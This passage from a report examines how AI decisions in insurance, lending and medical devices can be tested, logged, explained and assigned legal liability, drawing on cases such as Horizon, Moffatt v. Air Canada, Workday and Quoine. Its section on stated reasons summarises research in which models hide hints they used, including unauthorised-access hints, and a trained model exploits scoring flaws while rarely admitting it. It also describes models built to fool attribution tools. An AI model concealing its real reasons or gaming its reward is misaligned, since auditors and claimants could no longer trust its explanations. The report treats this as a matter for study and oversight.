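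Drapeau makes a more careful version of the argument. Drug makers have always depended on people who sometimes draw different conclusions from the same information, and on biological tests whose results naturally vary. They manage this variation by training staff, monitoring performance and naming a person who is responsible for each important decision. In his view, validation has always required a factory to know how much a process varies and to keep that variation within limits suited to the process's purpose, rather than to produce identical results.

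This is a good reason not to require determinism in all regulated work, but it doesn't show that a particular model is good enough. Drapeau gives no figures for human error and says that most organisations have never measured their own error rates. Without those measurements, they would struggle to set the pass marks that the draft annex requires.

Human inconsistency also does not justify adding more. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein regard inconsistency as a fault that organisations should reduce, and they count consistency among the advantages of rules and algorithms. A fault in the insurer's agent can also affect all 1,000 claims a day, while a handler's bad habits affect only her own files.

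### What tests can show

An organisation can estimate an upper limit on a system's failure rate without requiring identical outputs. Suppose the insurer picks 3,000 past claims at random, runs each one once and finds no wrong decisions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of 3/n. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

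At 1,000 claims a day, an error rate of 0.1% still means one wrong decision a day. The insurer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below the 0.01% that worried Nzsdejan.

The calculation is the same for a deterministic model and for one that uses random draws, as long as the insurer runs each test claim the way it would run a real one. A deterministic model would give the same answers again on the 3,000 test claims, but the insurer has already settled those. It needs just as many tests for either type of model to learn about future claims. The two types can still distribute their errors differently. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every claimant faces a small risk, or that the system fails the same small group every time.

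The inference is valid only if the test claims resemble those the agent will handle. Bhandari's client could have run 3,000 tests at the sterile site without learning anything about packaging. An average can also hide a higher failure rate for one type of claim. If only 30 of the 3,000 claims involve injuries, a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate for injuries is below about 9.5%. The draft Annex 22 would require enough test data for each subgroup to give "adequate statistical confidence", but doesn't specify how much confidence is adequate.

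The tests must also be independent. Running 300 claims ten times each through a deterministic model produces 3,000 results but only 300 tests, which raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. The agent will also look better than it is if the test claims were in the model's training data, or if the insurer keeps adjusting the agent until it passes. A version with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing with no failures, so if the insurer tries 20 such versions, each on a fresh set of claims, there's a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

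Fraudsters look for the kinds of claim that the agent gets wrong and then send more of them, so a random sample of last year's claims can't give the agent's failure rate on future claims. The sample also can't give an accurate rate if the people who check the results miss some of the errors.

Some decisions need identical outputs. If the law sets an allowance according to income and number of children, there is one right amount for each family, and a system that gives two different amounts for the same facts must be wrong at least once. Ordinary code can calculate the amount. When a decision requires judgement, knowing the error rate and making sure that irrelevant details don't change the outcome are more important than identical outputs. A deterministic mode is then mainly useful for testing and repair.

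### Approving changes in advance

A test result applies only to the version tested. The draft Annex 22 leaves the factory to evaluate each change as it arises. For medical devices, a law that Congress passed in December 2022 instead lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

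For example, the maker of the insulin pump might want to retrain its dosing model every year on new sensor readings. Its plan would specify which parts of the model can change, where the new data will come from, how accurate the doses must be before a new version is released and how the maker will inform users. If a retrained version missed the accuracy target, the maker couldn't release it under the plan. The maker also couldn't use the plan to turn the pump into a treatment for a different disease, since the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

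The new version doesn't have to give the same doses as the old one, since retraining is meant to change them. Each version must pass the same test, which makes the device's overall performance predictable, but individual patients may still be worse off. If both versions are right in 98% of test cases, the new one may be wrong about a different 2%, so the maker should also count the cases in which the new version does worse than the old.

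A change control plan only works if the manufacturer knows what will change. A company that builds its product on another company's language model can't describe or test an update that the provider makes without notice.

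## What makes an AI decision auditable?

Tests can estimate how often a system goes wrong, but they don't show what happened to a particular person's claim. Suppose that on 3 March the insurer's agent refuses a €1,400 claim for storm damage, and the claimant complains. An auditor would want to know what the agent did, whether it followed the rules in force that day, and why it refused. A good record can establish what happened and usually whether the agent broke a rule, but it is much weaker evidence of why a model produced one outcome rather than another.

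### Recording what happened

To reconstruct the refusal, the auditor would need at least the following.

| Field | What the insurer would store for this claim |
|---|---|
| Input | The form, photographs and repair bill as they arrived |
| Retrieved documents | Copies of the policy and the weather report the agent looked up |
| Model and prompt version | Identifiers for the parameters and the insurer's standing instructions |
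| Settings | Temperature, seed and number format |
| Output | The full text the model produced, including any stated reasons |
| Tool calls | Each command the agent issued, with its time and result |
| Approver | The handler who agreed, or the written authority that let the agent act alone |
| Effect | The refusal letter, the time it went out and the closure of the claim |

The insurer has to keep copies of the retrieved documents because a link to a weather service may lead to a different page by June. Storage is cheap. If each claim takes up 10 megabytes, mostly photographs, 1,000 claims a day add up to less than 4 terabytes a year, which fits on one hard drive.

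Logs tend to contain the least information about the person who approves a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says current logs cover system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, but argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and the AI, such as confusion about who was supposed to check what. A log might show that a handler clicked "approve" at 10:41 but not whether she had opened the photographs.

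An outsider also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record since it was made. A common method is a chain of hashes. A hash function turns any record into a short fingerprint, and in a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. In a toy version, the fingerprint is the remainder after adding the payment in euros to seven times the previous fingerprint and dividing by 97. For the second entry below, the sum is 450 + 7 × 36 = 702, which leaves a remainder of 23.

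| Entry | Payment | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes €950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,200 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | €450 | 23 | 38 |
| 3 | €1,900 | 24 | 32 |

If a dishonest employee changes the second payment to €950 but doesn't change the fingerprints, the second fingerprint no longer matches its entry. If he recalculates all the fingerprints, the last one becomes 32, and an auditor who received the original 24 when the log closed will notice the difference. The toy function is easy to cheat, since a payment of €547 would also give 23. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint.

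The chain protects entries only after they are written. It can't reveal an event that the software never logged, or show that an entry was true. It also fails if the insurer holds the only copy of the last fingerprint, because an employee with enough access could then rebuild the whole chain.

### The record and the re-run

Bassill wanted regulators to be able to re-run an old decision, but an auditor doesn't need to re-run it to find out what happened on 3 March. The stored output is the text the model produced that day, and the tool calls show what the agent did with it.

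The auditor can often check compliance without the model too. Suppose the agent refused a claim because the claimant reported the damage 40 days after the storm. The policy allowed 60 days in March but only 30 from April. The dates on the form and the March policy show that the refusal was wrong. An auditor who looked only at the current policy would conclude that it was right, so the insurer must archive its rules and the limits on the agent's authority, with the dates when they applied. If the policy requires "reasonable maintenance" of the roof, the record shows which evidence the agent had, but someone still has to judge whether that evidence justified a refusal.

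An auditor can learn more by re-running the model. If the set-up is deterministic and a re-run gives different text, the log names the wrong version or lacks part of the input. When the output involves random draws, the auditor can run the same claim 100 times. If the agent pays in 45 of those runs, the refusal was close to a coin toss, which a single stored output would not show. The auditor can also change one fact at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

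### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). This requirement takes effect with the other high-risk requirements, in December 2027 or August 2028.

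Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. To meet the requirement for other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each output and its circumstances, identifiers for the datasets, and a run number that lets engineers reconstruct how the model was built. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents or protecting logs from later alteration.

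Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Under Article 26, the deployer has the same duty for the logs it controls, and must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

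Six months is short for someone who wants to challenge a decision. If an applicant learns after eight months that a model misread her income, the deployer may have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep the log longer. If the Commission's final guidelines leave claims management outside the high-risk category, these duties won't cover the insurer's agent.

### Explaining a score

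One way to explain a model's result is feature attribution, which divides the result among the inputs. Suppose the bank's model uses only income and missed payments, the average applicant scores 650, and the bank refuses everyone below 600. An applicant with a low income and several missed payments scores 560. She would have scored 630 with her own income and an average payment record, and 610 with her own payment record and an average income.

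If an applicant scores 90 points below the average applicant because of her income and missed payments, the effect of each depends on which is added first. Adding income first lowers her score by 20 points, and missed payments then lower it by another 70. Adding missed payments first lowers it by 40, and income then lowers it by another 50. The Shapley value, a widely used method, averages over the possible orders and attributes 35 of the lost points to income and 55 to missed payments.

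The figures 35 and 55 are an exact attribution, but they don't show the applicant that she would have got the loan with either an average income or an average payment record. Only the combination took her below 600. The same model would also give different figures if the bank compared her with the average successful applicant instead.

A bank could also manipulate some attribution tools. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, probe a model with artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race on real cases but used harmless features on the artificial ones. The tools often gave those harmless features as the explanation. An auditor with access to the model itself is less exposed to this trick than one who receives only a report.

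Feature attribution is harder to use on language models. The roof claim may contain thousands of tokens, and removing one word can change the meaning of a whole sentence. A list of influential tokens might include "tiles", "not" and a date without showing how the model combined them.

### Do a model's stated reasons reflect what drove its answer?

A language model can also write its own explanation. If the agent runs on a reasoning model, the insurer could store the model's written steps with the claim. These steps read like a handler's note, but their usefulness to an auditor depends on what researchers call faithfulness, or how closely they match the process that produced the answer.

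In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Another was a message that gave the answer and said the model had gained unauthorised access to it. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. For the unauthorised-access message, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek.

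In a second experiment, Anthropic trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

In the insurer's case, the hint might be an old note in the file saying that a neighbour suspects fraud. The agent could refuse the claim because of the note but give worn tiles as the reason. An auditor who relied on that explanation would check the tiles and could miss the note.

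The percentages don't show how often this would happen with real claims, because the researchers planted hints that a model could use without working anything out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, responded in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025) that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. It repeated the hint tests with clues that took several steps to decode, and the models almost always wrote out the decoding. An agent that has to add up eleven repair items may therefore leave a reliable record of the sum but omit a prejudice that it could apply without working anything out.

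Other tests don't need planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, with a different argument each time. It found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. Researchers can also edit the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If cutting off half the reasoning doesn't change the answer, that half probably didn't determine it.

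*Lie to Me* reviews this research and concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a firm can't rely on a figure measured on someone else's model and exam questions. It also reports evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same divergence in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some providers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a firm that rents such a model may be unable to keep a record of the reasoning that may be more faithful.

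### What the EU Court of Justice requires

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that EU data protection law requires, and the CJEU had to decide what that phrase means.

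The European Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand and challenge the decision. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, and it doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information contains a trade secret, it must submit that information to the authority or court, which balances the interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) explains.

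The bank could meet this standard for the applicant who scored 560 by telling her that it used her income and payment record, that she needed 600, and that she would have scored 610 with an average income. An explanation written by a language model is riskier because, as the hint experiments show, a plausible reason may not be one the model "actually applied". A firm that copies the model's reasons into its letters would probably need other evidence that they are accurate, such as tests in which it changes the facts the letter relies on.

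### Are people easier to examine?

Defenders of automated decisions reply that people make up their reasons afterwards too. In a 1977 article, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None gave the position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. A claims handler's note may be no more accurate than the agent's about how the decision was actually made.

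Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can be easier to examine than people. If a bank officer refuses a woman a loan, nobody can find out what he would have decided if the same file had come from a man. He would remember the first file, and if asked, he may not know the answer or want to give it. With a model, an investigator can change the applicant's sex in the input and compare the scores. Kleinberg and his colleagues said this depends on regulation that forces organisations to keep the model, its training data and a record of the choices they made when building it.

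The argument works well for the bank's scoring model, which is frozen and takes a few fields. An investigator with access could test 10,000 altered applications in minutes. Some bias would still be easy to miss, since a model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity may use her postcode as a proxy for it. But the investigator can alter the postcode too.

The same test takes much more work with an agent. Suppose the agent refuses a borderline claim in 30% of runs, regardless of the claimant's name. If an investigator changes the name and runs each version once, the two outcomes will differ 42% of the time by chance. Even with 200 runs of each version, the difference between the refusal rates would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A deterministic mode removes the chance variation, but a new name could still change the decision on a borderline claim for reasons unrelated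 to prejudice, so the investigator would have to test many claims. The agent may also look up different documents when the name changes, unless the investigator supplies the stored ones.

Researchers can also test people with altered cases, but the results only show patterns across a group. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names drew about 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with typically Black names. This was strong evidence of discrimination in the labour market, but it couldn't show why a particular employer had rejected a particular applicant. Models have an advantage here because people can test a single decision, but only if they can run the version that made it. A refused claimant usually can't, and neither can the insurer if the provider has withdrawn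 the model.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Conventional software can be just as hard for an outsider to challenge. From 1999 the British Post Office recorded its branches' transactions in Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that there were over 700 convictions and that known bugs in Horizon were not disclosed.

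Horizon contained no language model and kept detailed logs, but the logs recorded what the software had done, which wasn't always what had happened in the branch. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen froze while a sub-postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the key several times, and Horizon entered the transfer four times, which left her £24,000 short on paper. A hash chain would have proved that nobody had tampered with those four entries, even though three of them were duplicates. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

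The law made computer records hard to contest. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in court had to show that the computer was operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this requirement served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the system worked. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that defendants are unlikely to have any without access to the system. *Evidence from computers*, by the barrister Stephen Mason, argues that the repeal effectively reversed the burden of proof.

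In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government instead attributed the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that a different presumption couldn't stop a party from misleading a court. This is true, but a prosecutor who has to prove that a system works will find it harder to avoid disclosing its known bugs.

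The Horizon case undermines the assumption that fixed rules and logs are enough to make software auditable, but it doesn't show that AI would be easier to audit. Once outside experts obtained Fujitsu's error records, they could trace particular shortfalls to particular bugs, but an auditor with full access to a language model may still be unable to explain why it refused a claim.

The Post Office's earlier accounting software, Capture, shows what happens when records disappear. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that when campaigners first raised Capture, the Post Office said it had no information about the system, so the campaigners had to piece the details together themselves (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Post Office is now opposing appeals by people convicted while using Capture, and its chairman has said it is unclear how far those prosecutions relied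 on Capture evidence (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

### Reforming the presumption

The presumption was still in force in autumn 2026. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption and admitted contested computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister. According to Lord Arbuthnot, the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Arbuthnot also reported the minister as saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires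 systems to meet formal test protocols.

In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The agenda describes the draft amendments as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so they would probably leave the presumption in place. They would belong in Part 20, on hearsay. The amendments in the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026, didn't change that part.

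American courts are also undecided. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held the proposal back for further study.

Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the British consultation, proposes three levels of scrutiny, from the strictest for complex probabilistic systems to the lightest for regulated, rule-based devices. An insurer's AI agent would presumably face the strictest level. But Horizon ran on fixed rules, so a court that judged software by its complexity alone might have examined it too lightly. Lighter scrutiny would therefore have to depend on whether someone independent had tested the system and whether the defendant could see the results.

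## Who is legally responsible when an AI decides wrongly?

Under current law, an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own money, make a contract in its own name or pay damages. Someone who can show that it decided wrongly must therefore sue a person or an organisation, and courts must attribute the system's actions to that defendant. Attribution is usually easy when the claim depends only on what the system did. It is harder when the claimant must also prove that someone was careless, knew something or caused the harm.

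### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded requests made after travel.

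In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of its website. He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

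The decision is a weak precedent. The legal scholar Hedley, in a 2024 paper titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires the claimant to show a lack of reasonable care. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline supplied no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, so he effectively inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. If the airline had produced a thorough test report, he would have had to decide how many wrong answers a careful company may give.

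### Can a claimant sue the software's maker?

Companies often rent the software they use to make decisions about people, and a person harmed by a decision may want to sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. According to his complaint, the companies rejected him every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

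US laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. Lin reasoned that Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it, and its software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. She saw nothing in the statutes that distinguished delegating to software from delegating to a person. Under her reasoning, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent, even if an employer used the program to filter out everyone over 40.

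One difficulty with treating the vendor as the employer's agent is that an agent legally acts under the control of the person it represents, and an employer can't inspect the vendor's scoring rules. In *Algorithm as Agent*, the legal scholar Chang replies that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, override a result or cancel the contract. For software that only recommends, Chang would look at what recruiters do with the recommendations. If they almost never override them, the vendor has in practice made the decision and should count as an agent.

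Chang finds support in California's October 2025 employment regulations, which define "agent" to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system. Chang also treats the plaintiffs' latest complaint as a sign that the law is converging on this view, but a complaint only shows what the plaintiffs are arguing.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action, arguing that the case was too expensive and complex to bring individually (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November Workday asked her to refuse and to dissolve the group bringing the age claim. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación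 de su software de IA* (2026), Workday argues that each customer configures the software differently, that employers make their own decisions, and that nobody has proved its tools evaluated most of the applications. Lin plans to hold a hearing on the class action in March.

The age claim could also fail on appeal. Lin's court reads the age discrimination statute as protecting job applicants from disparate impact, but two federal appeals courts have held that it does not, according to HR Dive.

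If Workday shows that the employers made the decisions, the employers can still be liable for them. The case is therefore about whether applicants can also sue Workday. If they can't, an applicant rejected by 100 employers through the same software would need to bring 100 lawsuits.

### What did the programmer know?

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, but if software makes a contract at night, it might be morning before anyone at the company knows about it. The leading case on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

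Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. One of its own programs placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there, using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, so it lost access to those prices. The offers on the exchange gradually dwindled. On 19 April Quoine's system used the few that remained to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

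That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had set it as a fallback so that the program could keep running when there were too few other offers to calculate a price from. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

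Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a party can escape a contract it made by mistake if the other party knew of the mistake. But neither side had known the trades were happening. The majority held that this did not prevent a valid contract. They cited a 2007 English case in which insurers were bound by policies that software had generated automatically, even if the insurers didn't yet know the policies existed.

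To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority looked at what Boonen knew. His program was deterministic, so they could trace its output to the instructions he had written. They asked whether, at any point from writing the program to the trades, he knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept such a price, and whether he had set the program to exploit that mistake. They found he had mainly wanted to protect his firm against unexpected events and had not foreseen this chain of failures. They also thought the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contract. Quoine lost on the contract claim but won on a separate claim for breach of trust.

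### When there is no programmer to ask

The court reasoned that a deterministic program does just what its programmer told it to do. That is true of B2C2's trading program but not of a language model in a deterministic mode, which may refuse the same claim every time even though nobody wrote an instruction that explains the refusal. The court's method depends on a person having chosen the rule that produced the output, which identical outputs don't guarantee.

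Suppose a claimant with a €1,400 repair bill offers to settle but types €140 by mistake, and the insurer's AI agent accepts. A court may then have to decide whether the insurer knew about the mistake. The company that trained the model has never heard of the claim, and the employee who wrote the agent's instructions did not anticipate typing errors. If the court looks only at what these people knew, the insurer can keep the benefit of an error that any claims handler would have noticed.

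Legal scholars had already criticised the trial judge's decision in Quoine on similar grounds. The Court of Appeal quotes Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, who thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as having known about a mistake that happened later. They also objected that if knowledge were required at the time of the contract, anyone who contracts through an algorithm would be immune from the doctrine. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could be said "to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers whose knowledge should count when such a system makes the contract.

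Jonathan Mance, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, would instead have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought a party should not be able to keep a windfall it would immediately recognise as an error, provided that reversing the contract would not harm anyone who had relied on it.

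Mance's test would also work for the insurer's agent. Without needing to know anything about the model, a court could ask whether a reasonable handler with the repair bill in front of her would have noticed that €140 was a mistake. But firms could no longer be sure that an automated contract would stand. The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade without reviewing each contract, so a court should not add that review afterwards.

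Other scholars doubt that AI requires a new legal theory. Mik (2022), in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, argues that existing principles easily accommodate automated contracts. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Contract Law and Technological Disruption*, treat the parties' choice to rely on technology as the central point of Quoine. *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* warns that people can describe a system as autonomous to promote the legal conclusion they want. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was independent shows the danger, since accepting it would have benefited the company that chose to use the chatbot.

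### Proving fault and causation

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, has published a statement on how English law would treat accidental harm from AI. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of liability. Where there is no contract, it expects negligence law to provide the main framework. Out-Law reports that the taskforce thinks developers and users of AI will generally not be liable without negligence. The main exception is the UK's product liability law, which covers physical harm from defective products, though it is unclear how that law applies to software.

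In a negligence case about an unpredictable system, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care in choosing, testing and monitoring it. The company can be liable even if nobody foresaw the particular output. If an insurer's tests found that its AI agent wrongly refuses one claim in 1,000, the insurer knows that some claimants will suffer, but not which ones. A court might still find that the insurer took reasonable care, especially if human claims handlers make more errors. A claimant could therefore lose a negligence case even after proving that the refusal was wrong.

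She would also have to prove that the carelessness caused the refusal. In its July 2025 paper on AI, the Law Commission says defendants might argue that an unpredicted output breaks the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. This argument is weak if the company was careless because it failed to guard against unpredictable outputs, since the output is then what it should have guarded against.

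Random variation creates a more serious problem. Suppose a careless update raises the chance that the agent refuses a certain type of valid claim from 20% to 30%. If the update never turns a refusal into a payment, it causes 10 of every 30 refusals. Courts usually require a claimant to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused her loss. Each refused claimant can show only a one-third probability, so they could all lose their cases, even though the update harmed a third of them.

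Determinism would help here. If the insurer had kept the old version and made both versions deterministic, the claimant's expert could run her claim through each. If the old version approved the claim and the new one refused it, that would be good evidence that the update caused the refusal.

### Defective software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, removes the need to prove carelessness for some types of harm. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI and software provided over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

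If the insulin pump's dosing software gives a patient an overdose, she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product's safety. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by software updates it controls, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

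The patient doesn't have access to the software, so the directive makes it easier for her to prove her case. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the pump was defective. It must also presume a defect if she shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

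If she proves a defect, and her injury is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. If the case is so technically complex that proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties weakens one of these presumptions. Until those duties apply, a claimant can't rely on a breach of them and would have to find a breach of another safety law, such as the rules for medical devices.

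Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can restrict this defence. If ordinary testing would have shown that a pump's model gives dangerous doses to patients like this one, the defect was discoverable, even though the pump maker might argue that nobody could have predicted the particular dose this patient received.

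The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The directive therefore helps in the pump case, but does little for most people who are refused a loan, a job or an insurance payment.

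A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped some of these people. It covered fault-based claims, including those for financial loss where national law allows them. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Fault-based claims over AI therefore remain subject to each member state's own rules.

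### How contracts shift the risk

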